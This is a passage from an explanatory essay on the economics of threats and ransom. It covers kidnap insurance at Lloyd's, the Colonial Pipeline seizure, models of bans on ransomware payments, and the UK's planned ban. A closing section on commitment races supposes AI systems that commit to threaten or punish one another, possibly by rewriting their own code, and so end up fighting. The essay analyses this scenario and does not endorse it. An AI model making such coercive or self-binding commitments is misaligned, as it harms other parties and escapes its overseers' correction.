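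When somebody kidnaps an insured person, the insurer provides a consultant who advises the family or employer on the negotiation. The kidnappers apply pressure until the extra money they can get no longer covers the cost of holding the hostage, which is known as "wringing the towel dry". The consultant tries to get them to that point at a low ransom. If possible, a relatively poor party negotiates, such as the family or a struggling subsidiary. Employers do not tell their staff about the insurance, so hostages cannot reveal it. The family never raises its offer in response to a threat of violence, because the kidnappers would then repeat the threat and make it worse. *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (Shortland, 2016) adds that consultants look for the least the kidnappers will accept, rather than the most the payers can raise.

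A kidnapper can still make money after the towel is dry if the opening offer was high enough. Suppose he has spent 10 on the kidnapping and holding the hostage costs him 5 a day. The family raises its offer by 8 on the first day and by 4 on the second.

| Days he waits | His costs | Net result if the family opens at 40 | Net result if it opens at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 − 10 = +30 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
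| 1 | 15 | 48 − 15 = +33 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| 2 | 20 | 52 − 20 = +32 | 14 − 20 = −6 |

In both cases, the threatener does best to settle after one day, because waiting longer would cost him more than it would bring in. But he makes 33 in one case and loses 5 in the other.

Families are tempted to pay quickly, and most of the cost of an excessive ransom falls on future victims and their insurers. Insurers could not use contracts to stop one another from overpaying, because ransoms vary naturally and nobody could prove that a consultant had cut corners. Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016), also by Shortland, describes their solution. About twenty competing firms at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, write or reinsure all kidnap insurance, and Lloyd's can exclude any firm that breaks the common procedure. The insurers also share information about outcomes in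 confidence. This helps with estimating costs, since consultants know what kidnappers in the area usually settle for. It also discourages kidnappers from killing hostages, because they know that nobody will negotiate with someone who has a reputation for doing so.

Shortland reports that about 98 percent of insured victims of criminal kidnappings return safely, and that most cases end with a payment of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Negotiating takes longer than paying at once, but most kidnappings are still short. A review of her book in CIR Magazine (2020) cites figures from the consultancy Control Risks, according to which 81 percent lasted less than a week and only 4 percent more than four weeks. Shortland's example of what happens without discipline is Somalia, where a few very large ransoms led to a surge in piracy.

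These figures show that hostages can be returned alive for low ransoms, but not that low ransoms reduce kidnapping. Insured hostages often work for companies that also buy good security advice, and nobody has compared them with similar uninsured hostages. One of Shortland's own examples suggests that keeping ransoms low contains kidnapping without ending it. For many years, pirates in the Niger Delta returned hostages within a week for around $10,000. They would be unlikely to continue for so long if they expected to lose money each time. Insurers can accept this because they only need kidnappings to be rare and cheap to resolve.

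The method has not carried over to ransomware, the crime of locking or stealing a company's data and demanding money. *Insurance as Crime Governance*, a report by the London defence institute RUSI based on a workshop with 25 specialists in the two crimes, found that cyber insurers had neither agreed on how to negotiate nor identified tactics to bring ransoms down. In *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware*, a more recent interview from King's College London (2026), Shortland says that insurers paid the first, small demands without question and that ransoms then kept growing. Hackers inside a company's network could also read its accounts, so there was little point in claiming it couldn't pay. Delay is also less effective, because a kidnapper has to feed and guard his hostage every day, while a hacker holding a key has almost no daily costs and the company may be losing business by the hour.

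### Getting the ransom back

In May 2021, hackers attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries a large share of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down part of its operations and paid about 75 bitcoins, worth $4.4 million according to CyberScoop (2021). It also told the FBI promptly. On 7 June, the US Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of the bitcoins. Investigators had used Bitcoin's public record of transfers to trace most of the payment to an address for which the FBI had the private key, in effect the password. The department said it wanted to make such attacks "more costly and less profitable".

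The seizure recovered 85 percent of the bitcoins, but these were worth only $2.3 million, about half of the dollars paid, because the price of bitcoin had fallen. The attackers kept about 11 bitcoins, then worth roughly $400,000. A group called DarkSide had supplied the software, and an affiliate had used it to carry out the attack. Elliptic, a firm that tracks cryptocurrency, estimated that the affiliate's share of the ransom was 85 percent, the same percentage that was seized (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). If so, the affiliate probably lost its whole share, while DarkSide kept its own.

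In the running example, taking back 85 of the 100 leaves the attackers with 15, a joint profit of 5 after the 10 they spent. If the affiliate bore all the costs, he has lost 10 while the supplier has gained the whole 15. That should discourage affiliates, but a supplier who can find new ones has no reason to stop.

Recovery also has to happen often. Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, said that day that the seizure was the first operation of its kind by the department's new ransomware task force, and she said elsewhere that officials could not guarantee the same result for other victims. If the authorities take back 85 from one ransom in ten, a threatener still makes an average profit of 81.5. To make threats unprofitable by recovery alone, the authorities would have to take back more than 90 percent of all ransom money.

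They need to recover much less if they also make arrests. In domestic kidnappings in the United States, families routinely pay with the FBI's help, and the FBI uses what it learns during the exchange to catch the kidnappers, according to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014). Suppose an arrested kidnapper loses his 100 and gets a prison sentence that he considers as bad as losing 1,000. Catching one kidnapper in twelve then makes kidnapping a losing business on average, even if every family pays. Ransomware gangs are harder to punish this way because some governments protect them.

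The prospect of recovery also makes targets more willing to pay. A target who expects to get 85 back puts the cost of paying at 15, so her critical risk falls from 20 to 3 percent. Similarly, better policing raised ransoms in Selten's model. Targets' greater willingness to pay does no harm as long as threateners expect to lose overall, but if recovery is less common than targets believe, more of them will pay and threateners will profit.

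The Colonial case does not show whether a seizure deters anyone. DarkSide announced its "retirement" soon after the attack, but the law firm Kramer Levin notes that the gang cited both pressure from US law enforcement and its own financial success. It may have stopped because it had earned enough, so its announcement is weak evidence of deterrence.

### Indemnities against meritless lawsuits

Someone who files a weak lawsuit only to get a settlement loses money if the settlement is smaller than the cost of filing. A company therefore wants its negotiators to offer little, but they may have personal reasons to offer a lot.

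Mullin and Snyder (2010), in *Deterring Nuisance Suits through Employee Indemnification*, analyse a company whose manager decides what settlement to offer. The manager personally bears part of the cost of a trial, but the company's owners pay for any settlement. Suppose a trial would cost 2 in total, the manager would bear half of that, and he receives a tenth of the company's profits. The trial would cost him 1 directly and 0.1 through lower profits, while a settlement would cost him only a tenth of its amount. He would therefore agree to any settlement below 11 to avoid a trial that costs 2. If the company indemnifies him by covering his share of the trial cost, the trial costs him only 0.2. He will then pay no more than 2 to avoid it, which is also what the owners would want.

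In Schelling's use of delegation, a clerk refuses because the harm falls on his employer. Here the harm falls on the clerk, so he gives in too easily unless somebody protects him. The indemnity makes him more willing to resist because it covers the harm from refusing, not the payment.

Mullin and Snyder prove that, in their model, indemnified managers always offer less and fewer claimants sue as a result. The deterred claimants all have filing costs higher than what a court would have awarded them. The table gives the shares of potential claimants who sue in a numerical example where the company's trial costs are 1 and filing costs and awards both average 3.

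| Arrangement | Settlement offer | Sue only for the settlement | Sue at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | 1.75 | 10% | 60% |
| Indemnity | 0.86 | 3% | 53% |
| Company fixes its offer before anyone sues | 0.49 | 1% | 51% |

These percentages follow from the model's rule that a claimant sues if either the settlement or the award exceeds his filing cost. Mullin and Snyder put the probability of a suit at 20, 6 and 2 percent, but those figures match only the claimants who sue and then settle. Their offer of 1.75 appears to assume that the manager receives half the profits. They state that he receives a tenth, and with that share their formula gives an offer of about 8, so the indemnity would make an even bigger difference.

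The last row of the table shows what full commitment would add. An indemnified manager chooses his offer after the claimant has sued, when it is too late to influence the decision to sue. A company that could fix its offer in advance would choose a lower one, because a lower offer could also deter claimants from suing.

Half of all potential claimants have cases worth filing on their merits, and the indemnity deters none of them. By the cost test these claimants are not making threats, but they also receive the lower offer, and more of them have to go to trial. Mullin and Snyder therefore find that the indemnity can either raise or lower total costs to society. They also have no data on actual lawsuits. They cite a 2002 survey in which 98 percent of US firms with more than 500 shareholders had liability insurance for directors and officers, but companies may buy it simply because managers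 dislike risk.

### When a payment discourages later threats

For a payment to reduce later threats, the threatener has to end up with a net loss, counted over everyone who shares the proceeds and averaged over all his attempts. Even this may not be enough, because a loss-making payment discourages only threateners who had expected to do better. Suppose others had expected the target to refuse and leave them each with a loss of 30. If they learn that she paid someone 5, they now expect to lose only 5, which makes threatening her slightly more attractive.

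Other potential threateners also have to know about the loss. A threatener can boast about the money he received and keep quiet about what he spent, and Shortland observes that news of outsize ransoms travels fast among criminals. Kidnap insurers keep everything secret, which stops a high ransom from attracting imitators but also means that few people hear about the low ones. The Department of Justice instead announced its seizure at a press conference, where everyone could see that the attackers had lost the money. Publicity works less well for a small settlement, because the target would be announcing that she pays and asking people to take her word that the threatener ended up worse off.

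Finally, the payment must not give the threatener a new capacity to make threats. Suppose he spends 10 on a threat, receives 5, and uses it to buy software that lowers the cost of his next threat to 2. A target who doesn't know about the software and offers him 5 again gives him a profit of 3. Money can help even a threatener who never makes a profit, because much of what he spends may be time. An armed group whose members guard a hostage for a month may lose more in working hours than it gains in ransom, but it can use the ransom to buy rifles, which it couldn't buy with working hours. *Closing the Gap*, by Shortland and Keatinge, notes that governments worry about kidnapping as a source of terrorist finance. Even a ransom that doesn't cover a terrorist group's costs can pay for its next attack.

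## When one payment endangers other targets: kidnapping and ransomware

When a ransom funds an armed group's next attack, the victims of that attack are rarely the people who paid. A target who refuses suffers the harm of 500, while the people the threatener would have approached next share the benefit. Deterrence is therefore what economists call a public good among targets whom threateners cannot tell apart. Nobody can keep others from enjoying a public good, such as street lighting, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Like other public goods, deterrence is often in short supply because every target would prefer somebody else to refuse.

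### A hundred targets

Suppose threateners approach each of a hundred targets once a year, do not know who will pay, and carry out the threat after every refusal. They gain 90 from each target who pays and lose 30 on each who refuses, so they profit only if more than 25 pay.

| Payers out of 100 | Threateners' average result | Do the threats continue? | Targets' total loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
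| 100 | +90 | Yes | 10,000 |
| 60 | +42 | Yes | 26,000 |
| 30 | +6 | Yes | 38,000 |
| 24 | −1.2 | No | 0 |

Refusals make the targets as a group worse off until enough targets refuse, and then the losses disappear. Persuading 70 targets to refuse nearly quadruples the damage, but persuading six more would end it. Real threateners have different costs, so they would give up gradually, but a partly successful campaign can still do more harm than good.

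One target can hardly affect any of this. If 60 targets pay and one of them refuses instead, she loses 400 more and the threateners' average profit drops from 42 to 40.8. Refusing together would be worthwhile. If 76 targets refuse for a year, the group loses 40,400 instead of 10,000, and it recovers the difference after just over three years without threats. Each refuser recovers her own 400 after four years, but if too few others join her, she loses it without stopping the threats.

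If threateners can recognise targets who will refuse to pay, they leave those targets alone. Refusing is then in a target's own interest, but it no longer protects anyone else, because a single payer among a hundred targets is still worth threatening. If threateners only have time for a fixed number of threats, they threaten one more payer for every refuser they recognise.

When threateners can tell only imperfectly which targets would pay, payers and refusers can both be worse off than if threateners couldn't tell at all. If only ten of the hundred targets would pay, threatening them at random loses money, so nobody tries it. But like the error-prone blackmailer discussed earlier, threateners who misjudge one target in six can still make a profit, and the refusers they threaten by mistake suffer the harm.

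### Communal blackmail

A threatener may even benefit when some targets refuse, as the extortionist with twenty victims does. *Blackmail, continued*, a post on LessWrong, describes this in American plea bargaining. Prosecutors threaten defendants with a long list of charges so that they will plead guilty to a lesser one and avoid a trial. Occasionally, prosecutors need someone to turn down the deal and get a ridiculous sentence, as an example to other defendants. A defendant who announces that she never accepts deals makes herself a candidate for that sentence.

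According to the post, if all defendants were updateless, they would all refuse, and prosecutors would have no reason to make the threat. Updateless defendants would also be safe in a mixed group if everyone could read each other's minds, because punishing them would not frighten the others. Neither condition holds in practice, so the post concludes that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in.

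Some commenters replied that refusers are safe if they can prove that they will refuse. Another pointed out that the prosecutor must also convince the other defendants that he can tell who really will refuse. Otherwise they will see refusers go free and try refusing themselves. One commenter imagined ten updateless agents among a thousand ordinary ones. With the running example's numbers, threatening and punishing the ten costs the threatener 300. Each payer who starts to refuse costs him 120, since he loses 30 on her instead of gaining 90. If sparing the ten would lead even three of the thousand to refuse, he does better to punish the ten.

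The commenters disagreed about how much prosecutors respond to incentives. One thought they follow a simple script, threatening everybody and seeking harsh punishment for anyone who refuses a deal. Another replied that they do this because it works, and that it works only because most defendants settle. He had seen estimates that over 90 percent of cases end in plea bargains, and courts could not handle ten or twenty times as many trials. He recalled an attempt to organise defendants in one district to refuse together, but not how it ended, and called their situation almost literally a prisoner's dilemma. It is a little more hopeful than that, because once so many defendants refuse that the courts have to drop most cases, each defendant does better to refuse too, though it is difficult to get that many to refuse in the first place.

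One suggestion was for the group to compensate the targets who would lose least by refusing. A target with good backups might lose only 150 by refusing to pay a ransom of 100, so 50 would cover the difference. If 76 of the hundred targets had such backups, a year of refusals would cost the group 3,800, or 38 per target. That is less than one ransom each, and the group would not have to pay it again if the threats then stopped.

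### When a ban on paying would help

Debabrata Dey and Atanu Lahiri, who study information systems, built a model to find out when a government should forbid ransomware payments. In the University of Kansas' *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers* (2025), Dey compares paying a ransom to polluting. A paper factory that fouls a river harms the fishermen downstream without having to compensate them, and a firm that pays hackers does the same to the hackers' next victims.

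Dey and Lahiri, in *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?* (2021), consider two firms over an endless series of periods. In each period hackers may break into either firm, and a firm that is hit must pay a ransom or suffer a larger loss. Every payment raises the risk to both firms in the next period. Suppose the ransom is 100, and each firm's chance of a break-in is 10 percent if neither paid in the last period, 30 percent if one did and 50 percent if both did. The firms count a cost in the next period as 90 percent of the same cost today.

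A payment raises the payer's own risk by 20 percentage points. For every 100 it pays, the firm should expect to pay another 18 in today's money (0.2 × 0.9 × 100), and those payments lead to more, for a total of 100/(1 − 0.18), or 122. But the payment raises the other firm's risk by the same amount. If both firms pay whenever hackers break in, they should expect every 100 paid to lead to another 36 between them, and the total is 100/(1 − 0.36), or 156. A firm deciding for itself ignores most of the extra 34.

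| Loss from refusing | What the firms do | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 122 | Both refuse | None |
| 122 to 128 | One pays and one refuses | Lowers the total cost, but hurts the payer |
| 128 to 156 | Both pay | Helps both |
| Above 156 | Both pay | Hurts both |

The second row exists because paying is more expensive when the other firm pays too. If both pay, one firm's payment leads to more payments by its neighbour, which raise the first firm's risk again. In the third row, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would agree to a pact against paying, but ransom payments are secret, so neither could tell whether the other had kept to it.

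If refusing costs 500, as in the running example, the firms are well within the last row. A ban would help them only if both paying raised the risk from 10 percent to about 99 percent. Dey and Lahiri concluded in 2021 that a ban is useful only in a narrow range of conditions, and that a government cannot easily tell whether those conditions hold because firms keep their losses private. They preferred to tax ransoms and partly compensate firms that refuse to pay. The two could be set so that the tax roughly covers the compensation.

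Dey and Lahiri are less opposed to bans in their later paper, *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks*. It extends the model to any number of firms, and the gap between private and shared costs widens as the number grows. Suppose a payment of 100 by one of five firms adds 10 to the expected ransoms of each, and those ransoms are also paid and raise later ones at the same rate. The payer's cost, counting only the effect of its own payments on itself, is about 111, while the cost to all five firms is 200.

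Dey and Lahiri also let the attacker choose how much to demand. Suppose that refusing costs 500 in the two-firm example, and that the added risk grows in proportion to the ransom. Both firms will then pay a ransom of up to about 206. At that price, each payment leads to so many others that it costs the two firms 794 in all, so they would be better off if neither could pay. The example is extreme, since hackers would break into each firm in 92 percent of periods. But Dey and Lahiri prove that in their model, an attacker who chooses the most profitable demand always sets it high enough that a ban on payment would help.

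Taxes look worse against such an attacker. *Ransomware Payments Should Require a Sin Tax*, which proposes a tax that rises on a fixed schedule, predicts that he will ask for less. If a victim will spend at most $1 million and the tax equals the ransom, the attacker can get only $500,000. With a lower demand, a larger share of victims must pay for him to break even, which should drive some attackers out. Dey and Lahiri also expect the demand to adjust, but they count that as a failure. *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* argues that the attacker's response may leave victims more inclined to pay than before the tax, and that a ban may then be the only remedy.

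Two more extensions affect how a ban should be designed. If hackers can tell which firm paid and attack it again, that firm bears more of the cost itself. An extra 20 percentage points of risk for the payer would raise the level below which the two firms refuse voluntarily from 122 to 156. And if a few firms face far greater losses than the rest, a ban on everyone may do more harm than good, so Dey and Lahiri suggest exempting them. Exemptions have the same weakness as no-concessions pledges that break for valuable hostages, because criminals who can choose their victims will look for the exempt ones.

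All these results depend on an assumption about what happens if nobody pays. In Dey and Lahiri's model, the risk falls to 10 percent and stays there, so firms would still sometimes suffer the full loss even if everyone obeyed a ban. In the hundred-target example, the threats stop altogether. The case for a ban depends largely on which assumption is closer to the truth.

### Kidnappings prevented and hostages lost

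In *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016), Brandt, George and Sandler sorted countries into three groups by how often they had made concessions, and used a statistical model that lets the rate of kidnapping shift over time. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 percent more from 1978 to 2013.

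Kidnappings and successful ransom demands may rise together over time without one causing the other. An armed group that gains territory, for example, can seize more foreigners and also hold them long enough to win a ransom. Governments also deny paying, which makes it hard to separate those that pay from those that don't.

The more specific claim that refusing protects a country's own citizens has weaker support. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), Brian Jenkins of RAND found little evidence for it. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the research institute New America, compared Western countries using data on more than 1,100 Westerners taken by militants and pirates since 2001. Kidnappers did not seem to take citizens of paying countries disproportionately often.

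These findings are compatible with those of Brandt and colleagues. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigners they can reach and learn their nationality only afterwards, an American refusal to pay gives all foreigners the same small protection. Comparing nationalities cannot reveal this shared benefit. It is also hard to know how many citizens of each country were within the kidnappers' reach, and without that number we can infer little about risk from a count of kidnappings.

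Nationality seems to have mattered more after capture than before it. In New America's data on hostages held by jihadist groups, about four in five from continental Europe, where several governments pay ransoms, came back, compared with about one in four Americans. Part of the gap may come from groups that wanted to kill Americans whether or not anyone paid. If payment explained the whole gap, refusing to pay would have to prevent nearly three quarters of kidnappings to avoid leaving more hostages dead or captive than paying does. Undoing the increase in kidnappings that Brandt and colleagues estimated for 2001 to 2013 would prevent only 39 to 47 percent. A policy could therefore reduce kidnappings and still lead to more hostage deaths, although this comparison is crude and leaves out the people whom groups attack with ransom money.

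Italy went further than a pledge with a 1991 law under which the authorities freeze the assets of a kidnapped person's family, so that the family has nothing to pay with. This is close to Schelling's idea of having one's assets impounded, except that the state does it after the kidnapping and without needing the family's consent. Kidnapping for ransom became rare in Italy during the 1990s, but it had been declining since its peak in the late 1970s, and police pressure and the rise of the drug trade gave gangs other reasons to abandon it. The freeze also gave families a reason to keep a kidnapping secret until they had raised the money, so official figures could fall faster than the actual number of kidnappings.

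### Who pays after a ransomware attack

Many of the figures on ransomware come from companies that sell services against it. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, put total payments in 2023 at $1.1 billion. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports that Chainalysis's estimate fell for two years, to about $820 million in 2025, and that fewer than 30 percent of victims paid, the lowest rate on record. Chainalysis can count only the payments it links to criminals.

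Fewer victims pay than before, but the average payment has grown much larger. A professional negotiator put it at $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 and $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. Suppose an attack costs a gang $50,000, including the risk of arrest, and a paying victim hands over $1 million. The gang breaks even if one victim in twenty pays. At a payment rate near 30 percent, the gang could stay well above break-even even though most victims refuse.

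Police records can be used to check the vendors' figures. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) combined these records with files from a company that helps victims respond to attacks, and studied 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023. Of the victims, 119 (24.7 percent) paid. The sample is not random. Earlier Dutch research suggests that only about 40 percent of victims report to the police, and those who pay quietly may be the least likely to do so.

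Victims whose backups were fully recoverable were much less likely to negotiate or pay. Backups mean they lose little by refusing, like some of the targets in the communal blackmail discussion, so nobody has to compensate them. Meurs and colleagues found no evidence that insurance made payment more likely.

Victims paid more often after a high opening demand and a discount than after a low fixed price, which is the paradox in the paper's title. Meurs and colleagues explain this mainly by selection. Hackers bargain with victims who seem worth the effort, and the victims who keep talking are those with the most reason to pay. Selection also affects their second dataset, 237 published negotiations with 23 gangs. No victim who exchanged ten messages or fewer paid or got a discount. Of those who exchanged more than a hundred, 86 percent got a discount, typically about two thirds, and 45 percent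 paid. In the police and company records, however, negotiations that lasted more days ended in payment less often. Neither result shows that talking more would have changed the outcome for a given victim.

Gangs also differ in how they bargain. LockBit 3.0 gave an average discount of less than 8 percent, and 7 percent of its victims in the sample paid. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of 22 to 41 percent, and about a third of their victims paid. Meurs and colleagues suggest that LockBit's inflexibility was a poor strategy, though its payment rate is based on only 45 victims, three of whom paid.

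Of the 119 organisations that paid, three never received a key and eight received one that at first worked badly or not at all. At least nine faced a further demand. After one paid €10,000, the hackers said this was the price per server and asked for about €1.3 million. The organisation had no backups but refused, and spent between €2.5 and €3.5 million on recovery. Reinfections affected only 3.6 percent of all cases, whether or not the victim had paid. New America's *(Almost) Never Pay the Ransom* (2019) cites a much higher failure rate from the security vendor Kaspersky Lab, with about one payer in five unable to retrieve the data. If the police records are the better guide, hackers usually do what they promised, and a victim's strongest reasons to refuse payment are its effects on other people.

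Victims seldom mention those reasons. For *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*, Voce and Morgan (2026) interviewed 33 Australians about attacks on their own or their employers' devices. Most of the demands were for several hundred dollars. The vast majority of interviewees had decided not to pay, chiefly because they distrusted the offenders. Many could also restore their files or realised that the threat was empty. One did say that he does not negotiate with blackmailers. Only one interviewee openly described paying, so the interviews reveal little about people who pay. But they suggest that much of the existing deterrence comes from victims protecting their own interests, and that it would weaken if hackers became more trustworthy.

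### Banning public bodies from paying

Refusing a ransom can be expensive for the city that refuses. Hackers demanded about $52,000 from Atlanta in 2018. The city refused and spent $2.6 million on recovery according to New America, or $17 million according to Dey and Lahiri. These sums overstate what refusing cost, since a city that pays must still repair and secure its systems, and New America thought some of Atlanta's consultancy fees were ludicrous. New America still urged Baltimore, whose mayor was wavering over a demand for about $100,000, to refuse as well. It warned that even his public hesitation might encourage further attacks on the city. It made an exception for matters of life and death, such as a hospital that can no longer treat its patients.

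Two cities in Florida, Lake City and Riviera Beach, paid ransoms of $500,000 and $600,000. Florida and North Carolina have since banned public bodies from paying, both from 2022, according to *UK: Kein Geld mehr für Erpresser* (2026) in the German magazine IT-Administrator. Comparing the number of attacks before and after the bans would be weak evidence of whether they deter hackers, because better reporting can make attacks seem more frequent, and a fall may be due to better backups or arrests abroad. Comparing the two states with their neighbours would help only if hackers consider state law when they choose victims.

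The United Kingdom announced a wider ban but had not enacted it by early December 2026. The government consulted on it from January to April 2025. *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*, on the legal news site Mondaq, reports that 72 percent of respondents supported a ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and 60 percent expected it to deter attacks on them. Ministers said in July 2025 that they would go ahead. The ban was missing from the 2026 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, and *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware. Resilience might*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, said the ban had lost momentum.

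On 3 December 2026 the Cabinet Office revived the proposed ban on ransomware payments in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware cyber attacks*. The ban is to cover hospitals, schools, councils and critical infrastructure such as power stations, and the government intends to put it in the National Security Bill. Medium-sized and large private firms will have to report attacks but may still pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the announcement gave no timetable and did not explain how the government would enforce the ban. According to Help Net Security, the BBC reported that organisations could face fines and that the ban would also apply when hackers have only stolen data and threaten to publish it.

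Much of the ban's effect depends on whether hackers know whom they have attacked. In early 2025, RUSI held a workshop with 38 participants, most of them senior people from industry. Some doubted that the ban would reduce attacks much, arguing that most attackers are opportunists who do not single out the UK and that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world's total. If British victims are 5 percent of the total, the ban covers one in ten of them, and 28 percent of those would otherwise have paid, then the worldwide share of victims who pay falls from 28 to about 27.9 percent. An attacker who picks victims at random would have no reason to change anything.

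Hackers who do check whether a target pays could leave British hospitals alone. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told The London Weekly that many of them might not have known that the UK doesn't pay, "and now they will". British public bodies already rarely pay, so he sees the ban mainly as a message. But hackers who get the message may turn to private firms. James Neilson, a sales executive at the security company OPSWAT, and the writer in Computer Weekly both expect this. The shift would protect hospitals but expose companies to more attacks. That may be better overall if a blocked hospital does more damage than a blocked factory, but it would add little to the deterrence that benefits everyone.

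The British ban also reverses the recommendation of Dey and Lahiri's model, because it applies to the organisations with the most to lose and lets most others pay. The best argument for this is that criminals target these organisations because they have so much to lose, and an exemption would make them even more attractive. The argument is strong if hackers believe that victims will obey the ban. If they do not, or if they attack before finding out whose network they are in, the refusal to pay harms patients without deterring anyone. A hospital director who faces deaths on the wards may also break the law and pay. The planned £90 million for cyber defence goes to small and medium-sized businesses, although the ban would be less cruel and more credible if more hospitals could restore their systems quickly.

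## When the threatener commits too, or disagrees about what is fair

A ban on paying, like any other refusal, deters only threateners who take it into account, and a threatener can decide to ignore it. Suppose a newly elected mayor with secrets to hide broadcasts a session in which a hypnotist makes her unable to give in to blackmail. If nobody can break the hypnosis, blackmailers will leave her alone, and soon every new mayor gets hypnotized this way. On the next election night, the local crime boss sends the winner a video of a hypnotist compelling him to blackmail her and to ruin her if she refuses, even if she gets hypnotized too. Getting hypnotized herself would now only guarantee her ruin, so she pays.

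The crime boss is using the mayors' reasoning, which is that threatening a target is pointless if she will refuse whatever happens. By the same logic, refusing a threatener is pointless if he will threaten and punish whatever happens.

### Fixed and conditional programs

In an online discussion of the mayor's problem, one participant wrote these strategies as short programs. A fixed program does the same thing whatever the other program is, while a conditional program examines the other program before it acts. The table shows the results, using the numbers from the running example.

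| Threatener's program | Target's program | Result | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens only if she would pay | Refuses conditional threateners, pays fixed ones | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Always threatens | Refuses conditional threateners, pays fixed ones | She pays | +90 | −100 |
| Always threatens | Always refuses | He does the harm | −30 | −500 |
| Runs her program to see what she would do | Runs his program to see what he would do | Neither program finishes | none | none |

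The threatener gains from a fixed program if more than a quarter of targets pay fixed threateners. Once the threatener has chosen his program, the target never does better by always refusing than by paying only fixed threateners. Always refusing helps her only if he learns of it while he is still choosing. So each side's fixed program works by influencing an opponent who is still flexible. If both are fixed, he loses 30 and she loses 500.

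The participant concluded that a commitment to refuse and a commitment to threaten are logically symmetric, because the programs only output ones and zeros, and which output stands for a threat is arbitrary. Any general proof that targets can protect themselves would also prove that threateners can always get their way. This seems right about the programs, but the payoffs are not symmetric. The threatener can get 0 by making no threat, while the target cannot choose to be left alone, and she loses far more than he does if they clash.

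She might still refuse a threatener whose program is fixed, on the grounds that he fixed it only because targets pay such programs, as with the man who built the boulder machine. But he can object to her refusal on the same grounds. The LessWrong writer Diffractor imagines two drivers in a game of Chicken who both reason this way. Each regards the other's insistence on a fair outcome as a threat and refuses to give in, so they crash.

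### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. If two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other, so both rush to commit first.

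An agent commits "first" if its opponent learns of that commitment before committing itself, regardless of clock time. An agent can therefore lose the race just by working out what its opponent will insist on before deciding what to insist on itself. This gives it a reason to commit early, when it knows little about the other party or about bargaining. If both agents do this without knowing about each other, their commitments may clash.

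Kokotajlo's main example is a pair of AI systems that both resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the limit. Both solutions are respectable ways to divide the gains from an agreement. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

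Suppose they have 100 units of a resource to divide, and the second system cannot use more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first system 67 and the second 33, because the most the first could get is twice the most the second could use. If each insists on the rule that favours it, they demand 117 units in total and are committed to fighting, even though both sincerely want only a fair share.

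Kokotajlo is unsure how serious this problem is, and he does not claim that this is the usual outcome. He agrees that damaging fights are rather rare in human society, but thinks this is partly because people find it hard to make binding commitments. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks what would have happened if she could have made that commitment binding. Software might be able to bind itself by rewriting its own code, even if it had not thought the matter through.

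### Learning weakens a bargaining position

Martín Soto, who worked on this question with Demski, argues that there is a trade-off between learning and keeping one's bargaining power. He says this leaves the main difficulty in place even for an updateless party, which may seem to have no need to race because it can wait and then do whatever it would have wanted to commit to.

A driver in Chicken who plans to keep going only if she sees the other driver swerve will never crash. But once the other driver learns of her plan, he will keep going to make her swerve. The same can happen if she bases her choice on a guess about what he will do, or on thinking about the incentives of the game. She may therefore prefer to commit after thinking for only a few seconds.

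With the payoffs used earlier, in which each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who cannot see the other's choice should keep going if she is more than about 95 percent sure that the other will swerve. If both drivers are 96 percent sure, they will crash. Neither made a reasoning error, since each did what looked best given her initial beliefs. Demski describes two updateless agents as racing to make the most uninformed decision.

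Soto argues that an agent cannot safely learn everything and then decide which information to use, because that decision will itself depend on everything the agent has learned. If the decision doesn't depend on the information, the agent is not really using it. An agent can choose what to learn, but nobody has found a simple rule for predicting which knowledge will weaken its position.

Kokotajlo raises a related difficulty for the idea of doing what a wiser earlier self would have committed to. We have to specify how much of the target's present knowledge that earlier self has. If it knows that a threatener is on his way and has already committed to carrying out his threat, it will advise the target to pay. If it knows too little, it may advise something obviously foolish in the target's actual circumstances.

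Some proposals try to slow the race or make it less dangerous. Under one protocol, a commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and its maker can withdraw it at the end of the delay after seeing what the others have done. This starts new races over who withdraws, which the protocol would need further rules to contain. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) originally argued that an agent can protect itself by not simulating its opponent until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and then claimed only that the method might prevent disaster when two demands overlap slightly.

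### When a fair policy is enough

A common response to these problems is to commit to a fair demand and to reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. The rule of accepting low offers just rarely enough to avoid encouraging them is one such policy. For the target of a threat, it means refusing most of the time.

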